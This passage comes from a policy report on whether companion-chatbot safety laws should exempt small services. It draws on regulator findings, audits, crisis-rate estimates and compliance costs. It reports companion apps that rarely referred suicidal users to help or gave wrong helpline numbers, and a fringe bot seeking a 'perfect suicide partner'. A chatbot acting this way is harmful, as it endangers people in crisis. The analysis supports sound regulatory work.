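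Scienceline reports that 23 of the apps suggested emergency care, but 18 of those first gave phone numbers for another country. Pichowicz told Science in Poland that even after a user named a country, only just over half gave the right number.

Because no app met the main standard, the test could not show whether larger apps met it more often. It did reveal a fault that any operator could fix cheaply with a list of crisis numbers by country. Popular apps can make this mistake too. Health Data Management's *Mobile apps offer suicide intervention potential, but oversight is lacking* describes an earlier review in which six apps gave a wrong helpline number, including two with more than a million downloads each.

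#### Fringe platforms

There is some evidence that the smallest services attract people at higher risk. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reviewed dozens of companion and role-play platforms. It found that as the most popular ones became stricter, users they had banned looked for others with fewer restrictions, including a new group of small fringe platforms. Some courted young users with characters built around self-harm, incest or coercion, and one popular bot was looking for a "perfect suicide partner".

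The investigation does not show how common such characters are across small services, since reporters look for wrongdoing rather than a representative sample. But it suggests one way risk per user could rise as size falls. If large platforms ban people for seeking dangerous conversations, those people will make up a larger share of users on the smaller services they move to. A size exemption could then excuse the services with the largest share of vulnerable users from having a crisis protocol.

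### Age checks

Large and small services differed less on age checks, mainly because few of either did them well. Brewster and colleagues found an age-check procedure at four of the ten general assistants and five of the 15 companions. They counted a form that asks for a date of birth as a procedure, so even these nine services may have accepted whatever date a child typed.

*Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of companion services with more than 500,000 monthly UK visits. Of the 16 services that had policies to examine, 15 had weak age verification. Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users, but *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of how young people use it, also describes its age limits as weakly enforced and easy to evade with a false age.

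Despite their popularity, these companies did not check ages properly. Much of this evidence predates the newest laws, and large companies may since have improved faster than small ones. Repeating these audits and including services with fewer than 100,000 users would show whether this has happened.

### How often crises arise

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's active users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05 per cent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

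The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* translated the first figure into 1.2 million people a week, based on 800 million weekly users. At the same rate:

- A service with 1,000 weekly users would have one or two such users a week. If crises arise independently, the chance of at least one in any week is nearly four in five.
- A service with 10,000 weekly users would have 15 a week, or about two a day.
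- A service with 1 million weekly users would have 1,500 a week.

So crises can be routine even for a commercial chatbot that isn't large. If half of Service B's 2 million monthly users open the app in a given week, it would have about 214 users in crisis a day. Even a quick human review of each case could occupy several of its 12 staff. Among the six users of Service C, the model on a home computer, a crisis would occur about once every two years.

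OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, because small differences in method have a large effect when an event is so rare. Detecting most real cases also means accepting some false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 users are truly at risk, and a detector finds nine of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It will flag about 19 people, more than half of them wrongly.

Multiplying a weekly rate by 52 doesn't give a yearly rate, because the same person may be in crisis for many weeks. OpenAI counted conversations, not suicides or attempts, so its figures show how often a crisis protocol would be needed but not how many lives it would save.

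### Why the rate may differ on companion apps

ChatGPT's rate includes people who use it only for spreadsheets or homework. A companion app has few such users and may attract more lonely people. Liao and colleagues cite a Singaporean survey in which one in ten residents turned to chatbots for companionship, and socially isolated people were more likely to do so.

A rough calculation shows how much the mix of users could matter. Qian and colleagues estimated that between 3.4 per cent (from Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations) and 39.8 per cent (from an OpenAI trial) of the use of general assistants resembles companionship. If all of ChatGPT's suicidal conversations involved people who used it in this way, and their share of users equalled their share of use, between about 0.4 and 4.4 per cent of them would have such conversations each week. At those rates, a companion app with 10,000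 weekly users might have between 38 and 441 people in crisis each week, instead of 15. The true figure is probably lower, because people who use ChatGPT for other purposes can also become suicidal.

Time spent talking also matters, since a person who talks to a chatbot every day has more chances to mention suicide. According to a co-founder, Character.AI's users spend about two hours a day on it. Qian and colleagues measured much lighter use on platforms that mix companionship with other purposes, averaging 16 visits a month of about six minutes each, or three minutes a day. Visitors to romantic and sexual companions returned only about three times a month, so some of these services could have a lower weekly rate than ChatGPT.

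Role-play could instead raise the measured rate, because a detector may flag a story in which a character wants to die even if the writer is in no danger. An operator would have to measure the rate on its own service, which requires a detector.

#### From crises to risk

The risk per user depends on how often users are in crisis, how often the chatbot responds badly, and how often a bad response leads to harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends combining test results with real-world frequencies in this way, because a failure rate alone is a poor measure of the danger users face.

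Only the first two factors have published estimates. The referral rates from Liao and colleagues imply that about 95 per cent of people in crisis would get no referral from a companion app, compared with 17 per cent from a general assistant. If crises were equally common on both, a companion app with 10,000 users would leave as many people without a referral as an assistant with about 55,000.

This difference would lower the break-even size for a crisis protocol on companions. In the earlier example, a protocol that prevented $10 of harm per user a year was worthwhile above about 5,300 users. If that example describes a general assistant, and harm rises in proportion to missed referrals, the break-even size for a companion would be about 900 users. The dollar values are invented, but the calculation shows why a threshold suited to general assistants could be much too high for companions.

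### How users are spread across services

Estimates of the number of companion apps depend on the definition. BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track* (2025) counted 337 apps with 220 million downloads by July 2025, using data from the analytics firm Appfigures. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) began with apps that offer a single companion and listed more than 130. Qian and colleagues studied 110 platforms, seven of which were general assistants.

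The 337 apps averaged about 650,000 downloads each, but a few dominate the market, so a typical app has far fewer. The top 10 per cent earned 89 per cent of the revenue. Users had spent $221 million through the app stores by July 2025. If the same share applies to that total, the other 300 or so apps had earned about $80,000 each since launch. Even the $221 million for the whole market is less than half of the $500 million in yearly revenue at which California's audits begin in 2029. The figure excludes subscriptions bought on websites, but it suggests that hardly any firm whose only business is companion chatbots will need an audit before 2032.

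Many people also use general assistants as companions. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, found that 36.7 per cent used ChatGPT, compared with 2.6 per cent for Character.AI and 1.6 per cent for Replika. Another 1.3 per cent used local or open-source models. The community's members may not be typical, but a law that covered only apps marketed as companions would miss many of these relationships.

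#### Users below each threshold

Wei and colleagues listed monthly visits for 16 platforms, which allows a rough estimate of how many users each threshold would exempt. Dividing the visits by 3 and by 16, the average monthly visits per person that Qian and colleagues found, gives a plausible range for the number of users. The table counts Character.AI's visits, listed only as "more than 100 million", as exactly 100 million. The list contains only popular platforms, so the last column adds 320 small apps with an assumed average of 5,000 to 20,000 monthly users each.

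| Threshold in monthly users | Share of users exempt, at 3 visits each | At 16 visits each | At 16 visits, with 320 small apps added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | None | 2% | 9–25% |
| 1 million | 2% | 10% | 17–32% |
| 45 million | All | All | All |

A threshold of 100,000 would therefore cover most users of companion platforms while exempting most of the services. A threshold of one million is riskier because whether a service is covered can depend on the assumed number of visits per person. At 16 visits each, CrushOn.AI has about 1,012,500 monthly users, but at 17 it has about 953,000 and would be exempt. The estimates also count users worldwide. About 4 per cent of visits to companion services come from the UK, so a service would need roughly 24 million users worldwide to have a million there.

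None of the 16 platforms is likely to reach 45 million users, even counting users outside the EU. A companion law with the same threshold as the Digital Services Act's top tier would probably cover no independent companion app.

These estimates could be far off, because the sources differ on even the biggest services. Qian and colleagues counted 13 million monthly visitors to all the mixed-purpose platforms together, fewer than Character.AI reports for itself. They relied mainly on website data, which misses people who use only the mobile app. Surfshark gives Character.AI and PolyBuzz almost equal traffic, at 6.4 and 6.2 million visits, while Wei and colleagues list more than 100 million for Character.AI and 19.1 million for PolyBuzz. Surfshark left out people who went directly to a site, which could explain much of the difference. All of these sources count someone who uses three apps as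 three people.

If Character.AI has 20 million monthly users, and each user of the other platforms makes 16 visits, the 16 platforms together have about 34 million users. The share of users on exempt platforms would then fall to about 1 per cent at a threshold of 100,000 users and 6 per cent at a threshold of 1 million, before adding any small apps.

A law covering every chatbot would exempt a much smaller share of users, since ChatGPT's audience is so large. But the share of users can be a poor guide to the share of harm. Suppose companion platforms have 20 million users and ChatGPT has 800 million, crises are equally common on both, and the referral rates from Liao and colleagues apply. Companion platforms would then have about 2 per cent of the users but 12 per cent of the people in crisis who got no referral. If crises were five times as common on companion platforms, their share of that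 group would be about 40 per cent.

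## What regulators have found at small and large chatbot companies

Regulators can demand information that researchers can't get by testing a chatbot from outside, such as whether anyone at the company reads users' complaints. The company answers that regulators have published suggest that the smallest companion chatbot companies had the weakest safeguards and lacked some that would have cost very little. Age checks were poor at companies of every size.

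### Four companion apps in Australia

On 16 October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent legal notices requiring the makers of Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI to explain how they had protected children between July and September. The table draws on their answers, as reported in eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, and on eSafety's 2026 survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17.

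| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children who had ever used it | 5% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Staff responsible for trust and safety | 37 | 6.5 | None | None |
| Models on which it checked users' messages for self-harm | All | Some | Half | None |
| Directed users to help when it detected self-harm | Yes | No, according to eSafety | No | No |
| Robust age checks | No | No | No | No |
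| Confirmed user reports about self-harm, worldwide | 642 | 28 | 2 | No rule against it |

In a survey of this size, 0.3 per cent is about six children, so the figures for the two least-used apps are rough.

Nomi's maker had seven staff and told eSafety that they spent time on safety but that nobody was dedicated to it. Character.AI had 37 safety workers, including 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors. eSafety considered even this number limited for such a popular service. If the app had 20 million monthly users at the time, it had about 540,000 for each safety worker.

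The staffing figures fit the fixed-cost argument, since a company of seven people can't keep a trained reviewer on duty at all hours. The missing referrals are harder to excuse, because even a very small company could do what Character.AI did, which was to check adults' messages against a list of terms about suicide and self-harm and refer those users to help. But the method is basic, and on Eichen and Leong's reading it would not satisfy the US state laws that require evidence-based detection.

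Chai told eSafety that when it detected an intention to self-harm, it switched to a different model that offered "resources and de-escalation". eSafety still listed Chai among the companies that did not direct users to help. The regulator did not test any of the companies' claims, so its findings don't show what a suicidal user of Chai would have seen.

Chub AI ran entirely on models that members of open-source communities had adapted and shared. It did not check the models' output, and relied instead on choosing models it thought less likely to generate adult content. eSafety considers companies responsible for filtering users' messages and the replies even when they use other people's models.

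All four companies relied on app store ratings, users' own statements or both to determine users' ages. Chai took no action against users it found to be under its minimum age, while the other three said they banned or suspended underage users.

In March 2026 eSafety reported that Character.AI had introduced age checks for Australians and removed its chat function for under-18s. Chai had stopped offering free chats, which may put off some children but does not verify anyone's age. Nomi had promised further age assurance, and Chub AI had blocked Australian users.

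eSafety presents Chub AI's departure as a result of the notices, but its own report dates the block to 1 October, two weeks before it sent them. Earlier contact with the regulator or the approach of Australia's new codes could explain the timing. Before it left, Chub AI had shown some Australian users a message saying that the law restricted certain content and asking them to use a VPN, a tool that can hide a user's location. Anyone who followed that advice could probably get around the later block too.

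### Replika and Novi

Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on the companion app Replika in February 2023, and on 19 May 2025 announced a €5 million fine for its maker, the US company Luka. The authority found that Luka had no age checks at the time of the block, although the company said minors could not use the app. Luka had also failed to identify a legal basis for processing users' data. It later added an age check, but the authority still found several deficiencies in it. An appeal was pending when the authority announced the fine.

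Italy's case against Replika rested on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has no minimum company size for the duties at issue. Replika had about an eightieth of Character.AI's web visits, according to Surfshark. A €5 million fine would equal 20 months of revenue for Service B, the companion app with 12 staff. Italy was able to act under privacy law before any country had passed a companion chatbot law, but the published findings do not cover how Replika responded to users in crisis.

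Novi, the operator of the companion site Joi.com, is the closest real counterpart to Service B. According to Ofcom (2026), it had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025 and between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK. Like Service B, it would meet a threshold of one million users only if the law counted users worldwide.

Ofcom, the UK regulator, opened an investigation into Novi Ltd on 15 January 2026. *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026) raises concerns that Novi may not have used highly effective age checks to keep children from pornography, and may not have made and kept a written assessment of whether children can access the service. The assessment costs little, and a company that skips it may not know that it must use age checks. Ofcom's case page, which gives no reply from Novi, still listed the investigation as open in June 2026.

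Ofcom also began investigating the social network X over its Grok chatbot in January 2026, as Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* notes. But Ofcom said it was still considering whether to investigate xAI, the much larger company behind the standalone Grok service, under the pornography rules. These decisions depended more on what a chatbot could generate than on how many people used it.

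### The US inquiry into seven companies

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. Crowdfund Insider's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Chatbots and Student Loan Scams* (2025) lists them as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Instagram belongs to Meta, so the orders went to six corporate groups.

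The FTC ordered the companies to explain what they had done, if anything, to evaluate their chatbots' safety, limit harm to children and tell parents about the risks. It did not accuse any of them of breaking the law. According to Bitdefender's *FTC Demands Answers from AI ‘Companion’ Makers on Kids’ Safety*, the companies had 45 days to answer, and the agency typically combines or anonymises what it learns before publishing it. The FTC does not appear to have published any findings from this inquiry.

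Even a full report would contain little about small operators, because Chai, Nomi and Chub AI received no orders, and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, was probably the smallest recipient by revenue. It was also the only company that both American and Australian regulators questioned.

### Character.AI, large by users and small by revenue

The FTC treated Character.AI as one of the major companies, while eSafety described it and the three other companies it questioned as relatively small. Both descriptions are reasonable. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the app had about 12 million monthly active users. Its revenue in August 2026 was $5.3 million, or about $64 million a year at that rate. The article takes its main figures from a sworn statement that the chief executive filed in the company's bankruptcy case.

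Another court filing counted about 163 million current and past users. The sale of the app covers 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A threshold based on "users" could therefore be applied to any of three very different numbers for the same app.

The table applies thresholds from earlier sections to Character.AI, assuming that each had been in force since the service launched and had covered it. The first row instead uses the dates the laws took effect.

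| Test | Character.AI's position | When it would have been covered |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum size (New York's first law, California's SB 243) | Had users in both states | November 2025 in New York, January 2026 in California |
| 100,000 monthly users (China) | About 12 million | Probably by 2023 |
| 1 million monthly users (Nebraska's original bill) | About 12 million worldwide | Probably by 2023 |
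| 1 million monthly visitors and $50 million in revenue (2021 federal bill) | Revenue may have reached $50 million in 2026 | 2027 at the earliest, if the test used the previous year's revenue |
| $500 million in revenue (California's audits) | About $64 million a year at its peak rate | Not until the exemption ends in 2032 |
| 45 million EU users (Digital Services Act) | About 12 million worldwide | Never |

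The $50 million test would have applied far too late. Even if subscriptions had brought in their peak of $2.8 million a month throughout 2025, and advertising $2.5 million a month from July, the two together would have earned less than $50 million that year. In January 2024, the month before the death that led to the *Garcia* case, subscription revenue was about $0.6 million.

Character.AI's revenue also rose as the app became less dangerous. The company had once reported more than 20 million monthly users. By the time its revenue peaked, it had about 12 million and no longer allowed under-18s to hold open-ended chats, the app's riskiest feature. A revenue threshold would therefore have come closest to covering the app after those changes.

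#### Bankruptcy and sale

Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Several families had sued it, saying that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the app.

Character.AI's bankruptcy filings are weak evidence that safety duties bankrupt chatbot companies. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026. That is about $7 million a month, more than it earned in its best month. The company said its legal costs had contributed to the bankruptcy, but Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company also said the business would have been unsustainable even without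 those costs.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the app with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million, partly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The sales still needed court approval, and a hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

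A sale can reset some measures of a company's size. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an investment fund formed the buyer in November 2026. The buyer had no revenue in the previous calendar year. A rule that favoured companies less than two years old could also treat a four-year-old app with 12 million users as a newcomer. The sale itself would not change the number of monthly active users. A law that uses revenue or company age could avoid the problem by counting the previous owner's figures.

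Officials from 39 states and the District of Columbia tried to attach nine conditions to the sale of Character.ai, but the draft contract left them all out, according to Rijo (2026), *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

### Which companies regulators see

These cases are unlikely to include a service with a few thousand users, however dangerous it is. eSafety questioned four of the companion apps most popular with Australian children, and said that choosing them did not mean they were worse than others. When Ofcom began enforcing the UK's age-check rules for pornography, it prioritised sites by user numbers and risk of harm.

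Complaints also draw regulators' attention to large services. If one user in 100,000 complained each year, Character.AI's 12 million users would make 120 complaints a year, while an app with 20,000 users would receive one every five years, even though the risk per user would be the same.

Even the counts that companies report can be misleading. eSafety asked for the number of user reports that each company had confirmed as breaches of its own terms. Chub AI's terms did not mention self-harm, so it had no self-harm breaches to report. Character.AI's 642 reports may partly reflect clearer rules and more staff reading complaints. To compare companies fairly, a regulator would need to question the companies behind a random sample of apps, including obscure ones, and check their answers by testing the chatbots.

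### Whether small services comply, leave or ignore orders

Regulators have finished too few chatbot cases to show whether safety duties should depend on a service's size. The nearest evidence comes from pornography sites, because Ofcom enforces age-check duties against them as well as against the chatbot company Novi. The companies that run these sites are often little known, although some of the sites have large audiences.

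Some providers complied only after a fine. Ofcom fined AVS Group £1 million for inadequate age checks and, according to Mondaq's *What's that coming over the hill*, another £50,000 for failing to respond to an information request. Ofcom's *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd's compliance* records that the company missed the payment deadline but introduced suitable checks on all 18 websites under investigation. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) announced fines totalling £730,000 for another provider, which had already added age checks.

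Other companies were harder to hold responsible. Antoniou (2026), in *Ofcom steps up Online Safety Act enforcement*, describes a case against 8579 LLC, which ran several pornography sites. Two of them apparently passed to another company, Reply Buzzer, before Ofcom reached a provisional decision, and Ofcom made no final findings about them. A third was still breaking the rules when Ofcom issued its final decision. A small chatbot operator could transfer its app in the same way, and a regulator that has to start again with each new owner may never reach a decision.

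Large companies can also be slow to comply. In 2025 Ofcom reviewed 104 risk assessments from large and small services and had serious concerns about 11 of them. All 11 providers sent revisions or more information, but Snapchat's first revision was still inadequate. Of the 11, Ofcom put only Snapchat through a formal process with a final opportunity to comply, and Snapchat then substantially raised its estimates of the risks to users.

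## What compliance costs, and how firms behave near a threshold

The pornography sites that Ofcom fined could have checked ages for a few pence per visitor. They may have worried more about losing visitors who would not prove their age. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) has evidence on both costs from pornography, social media and dating services. A crisis protocol depends more on staff time than age checks do, so its cost per user can vary much more with the size of the service.

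### Age assurance

Providers that used outside suppliers paid a median of about £0.06 per age check, and none averaged more than £0.30. Biometric Update's *Ofcom's new children's safety codes require highly effective age checks* gives a figure of around 12 cents, which appears to come from the Age Verification Providers Association, the suppliers' trade group. If 5 per cent of users are children, checking every user at £0.06 each is worthwhile once the benefit to each child exceeds £1.20.

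The price per age check excludes set-up costs. Providers that could give a figure for these mostly reported tens of thousands of pounds for engineering, testing and user support. Suppose set-up costs £20,000 and each user is checked once, at £0.06 per check. In the first year, an app with 5,000 users would pay £4.06 per user, while one with 2 million would pay £0.07. Some suppliers also offer volume discounts, which further favour large services.

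Companies can also build their own systems. Some told Ofcom that these cost tens of millions or even the low hundreds of millions of pounds a year to run worldwide, although this seems to be a small share of their turnover.

Ofcom concluded that direct costs were not prohibitive for the providers it analysed, but it had few figures for small services. Trade associations, suppliers, civil society groups and some services told it that small firms bear a disproportionate burden, and some linked the cost to decisions to block UK users. Less popular pornography sites were less likely to check ages. Ofcom suggests they may find the costs harder to absorb, but these sites may also expect the regulator to overlook them.

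Companies that overrate their existing safety checks will underestimate the cost of complying. In research for the UK government, most organisations said they already had systems that would meet the majority of the new online safety requirements. AVPA objected that about a third of children on social media still had a false adult age, according to Biometric Update's *Govt assessment of online safety gets it wrong on age assurance*.

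Losing users can cost a service more than the age checks themselves. Daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third after UK age checks began, although hidden VPN use may explain part of the drop, and some of the missing visitors were presumably children. If Service B, the companion app with 12 staff, lost a third of its 200,000 UK users, it would lose about €100,000 a year at its average revenue of €1.50 per user, while checking all 200,000 would cost £12,000. The loss could be much smaller if most of those who left were non-paying users. One provider told Ofcom that its revenue had held steady because the remaining users were more engaged.

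An exempt competitor would avoid both costs, so a threshold can be worth far more to a firm than the price of the checks.

Age signals from devices could remove the fee for each age check. From 2027, Californian parents will be able to set a child's phone or computer to send apps one of four age brackets, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers must treat this signal as the main evidence of a user's age. Legislators also proposed extending the system to websites. A small operator would still have to connect its app to the signal. The signal would also identify a child who borrows a parent's phone as an adult.

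### Crisis detection

The cheapest method is to rely on the model's built-in behaviour. But the companion apps that Liao and colleagues tested rarely referred suicidal users to help, while general assistants usually did. An operator that changes a model for role-play may therefore remove a built-in safeguard and not know it without testing.

A separate classifier, a program that sorts messages by risk, provides a second check. Building one requires example conversations, clinical advice and repeated testing, which are mostly fixed costs. A small firm can avoid many of these costs by using another company's classifier. In 2024, for example, OpenAI was offering developers a free tool that flags messages about self-harm.

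If the operator pays for detection, the cost depends on how much of each conversation the classifier processes. Suppose each user sends 200 messages a month and a supplier charges $0.10 per million tokens, the word fragments by which suppliers price their models (all these figures are invented). Checking only each new message, at 100 tokens, would cost Service B about $48,000 a year for its 2 million users. Checking 1,000 tokens of conversation with each new message would cost $480,000, or about a seventh of its revenue.

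Service B could instead run the cheap check on every message and read the context only for the 5 per cent that look worrying. This would cost about $72,000, but any indirect remark that the cheap check missed would never be read in context.

Human review has a much larger fixed cost. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes about five full-time reviewers on 35-hour weeks. The table assumes each reviewer costs €50,000 a year and spends ten minutes on a case. It also assumes half of a service's monthly users are active in a given week, and applies OpenAI's crisis rate of 0.15 per cent of weekly users to estimate the number of cases.

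| Monthly users | Cases a week | Reviewers | Yearly cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 15 | 5 | €12.50 |
| 2 million (Service B) | 1,500 | 7 | €0.18 |
| 150 million (Service A in the EU) | 112,500 | 536 | €0.18 |

The cost per user stops falling at about 1.3 million monthly users, when the minimum team of five is fully occupied. If crises were four times as common on companion apps, this would happen at about 340,000 users. False alarms would lower that number further, and busy evenings would require more staff.

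Small apps could reduce their costs by sharing reviewers. Fifty apps with 20,000 users each would have about 750 cases a week between them, which five reviewers could handle for €0.25 per user a year. Service B has enough cases to employ its own team, but seven reviewers would cost about 12 per cent of its revenue and increase its staff by more than half.

### Incident reports and audits

Character.AI had 642 confirmed reports about self-harm over three months and Nomi had two, according to figures collected by Australia's regulator. If each report took an hour to handle, the work would occupy about one and a half full-time staff at Character.AI and take two hours at Nomi. Both companies would also have to read the reports they did not confirm.

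Storing records is cheap by comparison. If each message takes 500 bytes, Service B's users produce about 200 gigabytes of text a month. Storing three years of it at $0.02 per gigabyte a month would cost less than $2,000 a year. Protecting such sensitive records from theft could cost much more.

Short deadlines are harder for small firms. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to companies including Google and the maker of Nomi, asking them to log incidents and corrective measures publicly. The letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces in part, gives 24 hours as an example of a deadline for responding to high-risk outputs. To meet it, Nomi's seven staff would probably have to take turns on call at weekends.

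California's debate over audits produced little information about their price. California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) notes that trade groups called the audits expensive, but its summary of their objections includes no figure. It lists "significant" one-time costs for the attorney general to write the audit rules and "major" yearly costs to report on the audits, also without amounts. It has no objective estimate of the number of operators in the state.

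The price of an audit will depend partly on who can do it. The California Society of Certified Public Accountants asked for accountants to be exempt from the new rules for auditors because they already follow professional standards. A larger supply of auditors could lower prices, but an accounting qualification doesn't prepare someone to test how a chatbot responds to a suicidal child.

Suppose a company needs a $100,000 audit every two years. The yearly cost of $50,000 would be 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in Adam's Law, about 1.4 per cent for Service B, and more than 60 per cent for an app that earned $80,000 a year. A threshold of $5 million would keep the cost at or below 1 per cent of revenue for every company that had to pay it.

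In an impact assessment concerning the Online Safety Act's size categories, the UK government (2024) put the net cost to business at £15.4 million a year in 2019 prices. That figure is a poor guide to what a small chatbot operator would pay for an audit, because it is only a total and covers a different set of duties.

### French firms at 50 employees

The best-known evidence on how firms respond to a threshold comes from French labour law. A firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council, which represents its staff, and a health and safety committee. It also had to share profits with its workers and report more information to the government.

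*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of these duties from French tax records for 1995 to 2007. Firm sizes usually follow a smooth curve, with fewer firms at each larger size. The French curve had a bulge just below 50 employees, a dip from 50 to about 59, and fewer firms than expected at every size above that. A fixed cost alone would produce the bulge and the dip, but the shortage of larger firms suggests a cost that rises with each employee.

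They estimated that the rules cost firms the same as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. The fixed part of the cost was negative, which they thought might reflect savings from the information firms had to collect. At exactly 50 employees, the total cost was only about a fifth of one worker's wage. Even a cost this small can deter growth, because a firm whose ideal size is 51 loses little by stopping at 49. About 12 per cent of firms with 49 employees had the same number a year later, compared with 4 per cent of firms with 47.

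This result weakens the usual case for exempting small firms, since Bradford's break-even formula uses a fixed cost to justify an exemption. The loss to the French economy was 3.4 per cent of GDP in the main estimate, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. Those figures can't be applied to chatbots, because they depend on France's wages and unemployment, and because an app can gain millions of users with very few employees.

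#### Firms that reported 49 employees and had more

In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (2022), Askenazy, Breda and colleagues found that the bulge in the number of firms just below 50 employees came from what employers wrote on their tax returns. It disappeared when they counted employees from payroll records. The share of firms that under-reported their workforce rose from about 50 per cent to 70 per cent at the threshold. Under-reporting by one person jumped among firms with 50 employees, by two among firms with 51, and so on, which honest mistakes would not produce.

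Firms risked little by doing this, because the headcount on the tax return did not affect their tax and a false figure carried no tax penalty. But that figure was often the only public information about a firm's size. Unions and employees relied on it, so in practice the duty depended on the headcount a firm declared. The share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, rose from about 25 per cent to 60 per cent when the declared headcount passed 49.

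Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, also found signs that the threshold had only limited effects on firms' performance and growth. If so, the rules cost less than earlier studies estimated. But Garicano and colleagues report similar costs from payroll data, because their estimate depends mainly on the shortage of firms well above 50 employees. The size of the cost is still disputed, but the evidence of false reporting is strong.

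### Apps after the EU's privacy law

A law with no general exemption for small app developers may drive apps off the market and deter new ones, as the GDPR appears to have done. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect in May 2018, and the number of new apps then fell by 47.2 per cent. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had developed.

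The claim that the GDPR drove out a third of apps is probably too strong. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the time. The Play Store lost more than 116,000 apps in a single day, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no comparable drop.

The fall in new apps is better supported, because Janßen and colleagues found that launches also fell by about half in Apple's store. But the law applied to any firm that processed EU residents' data, wherever it was based, so they had no clear group of unaffected apps to use as a comparison.

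The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of launches, so the missing apps included some that many people would have used. Developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, so a cost at launch can deter some that would have become popular. This is an argument for keeping the duties on new chatbots cheap and simple. In the German survey, 85 per cent of developers complained of administrative burdens and 36 per cent of not knowing the law's details. A standard crisis notice would mostly avoid these problems.

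Janßen and colleagues estimated that the fall in launches would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by 32 per cent, but they did not count the value of better privacy. A similar calculation for chatbots would count the disappearance of a popular companion app as a loss to consumers, even if the app encouraged users' suicidal thoughts.

### How a user threshold would differ

A firm can choose not to hire a fiftieth employee, but an app's operator has less direct control over how many people use it. The operator can slow growth by closing registration, cutting advertising or blocking a country, but it can't easily hold a popular app just below 100,000 monthly users. Bunching in the true number of users would therefore probably be weaker than it would have been among French firms if they had really stopped hiring at 49 employees.

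False reporting could be a bigger problem. French researchers could check employers' claims against payroll records, but a regulator may have only the operator's own count of its users. It could compare that count with app store downloads or with the operator's bills from its model supplier. Operators can also choose a favourable definition without lying, as the dispute over which Zalando customers to count showed.

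Splitting a service is another way to stay below a threshold. An operator with 150,000 users could divide its characters between two apps, each with 75,000 users, and run both on the same software with the same staff. A law can prevent this by adding up the users of all the apps that one company controls, as the Digital Services Act does with the staff and turnover of linked companies.

The speed of growth matters too. Until 2019, a French firm had to exceed the threshold for 12 months within a three-year period, and then had another year to comply. An app that starts with 1,000 users and doubles every week passes 100,000 in seven weeks. Under the French timetable, it would not have to comply for about two years, and by then its users might have moved to another app.

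AI coding tools have probably reduced some fixed costs since these studies. If they cut the set-up cost of age checks from £20,000 to £2,000, the app with 5,000 users would pay £0.46 per user in the first year instead of £4.06. They do much less to reduce the cost of keeping a trained person available overnight. The tools also make it easier for one person to launch a companion app, so a regulator may have many more tiny operators to watch.

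## Self-hosted open models: who owes the duty when the user runs the software

People who want a companion chatbot can run one themselves instead of joining a company's app. Free programs can download an open-weight model and run it on a good home computer, often within an hour. The thresholds in chatbot laws are mostly based on things a company has, such as customers, revenue or staff. When people run the model themselves, legislators first have to decide whether anybody owes the duties.

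### Five ways to use an open-weight model

People use the phrase "open model" for arrangements that the law treats very differently:

- A person downloads a model and a chat program, such as LM Studio, and talks to the model on their own computer, with no internet connection.
- The owner of Service C runs a model at home and gives five friends access to it.
- A school or clinic runs a model on its own server, perhaps to keep pupils' or patients' data in the building.
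- A company downloads an open-weight model and sells access to it. Customers see an ordinary app. Chub AI, which Australia's regulator questioned, relied on models of this kind.
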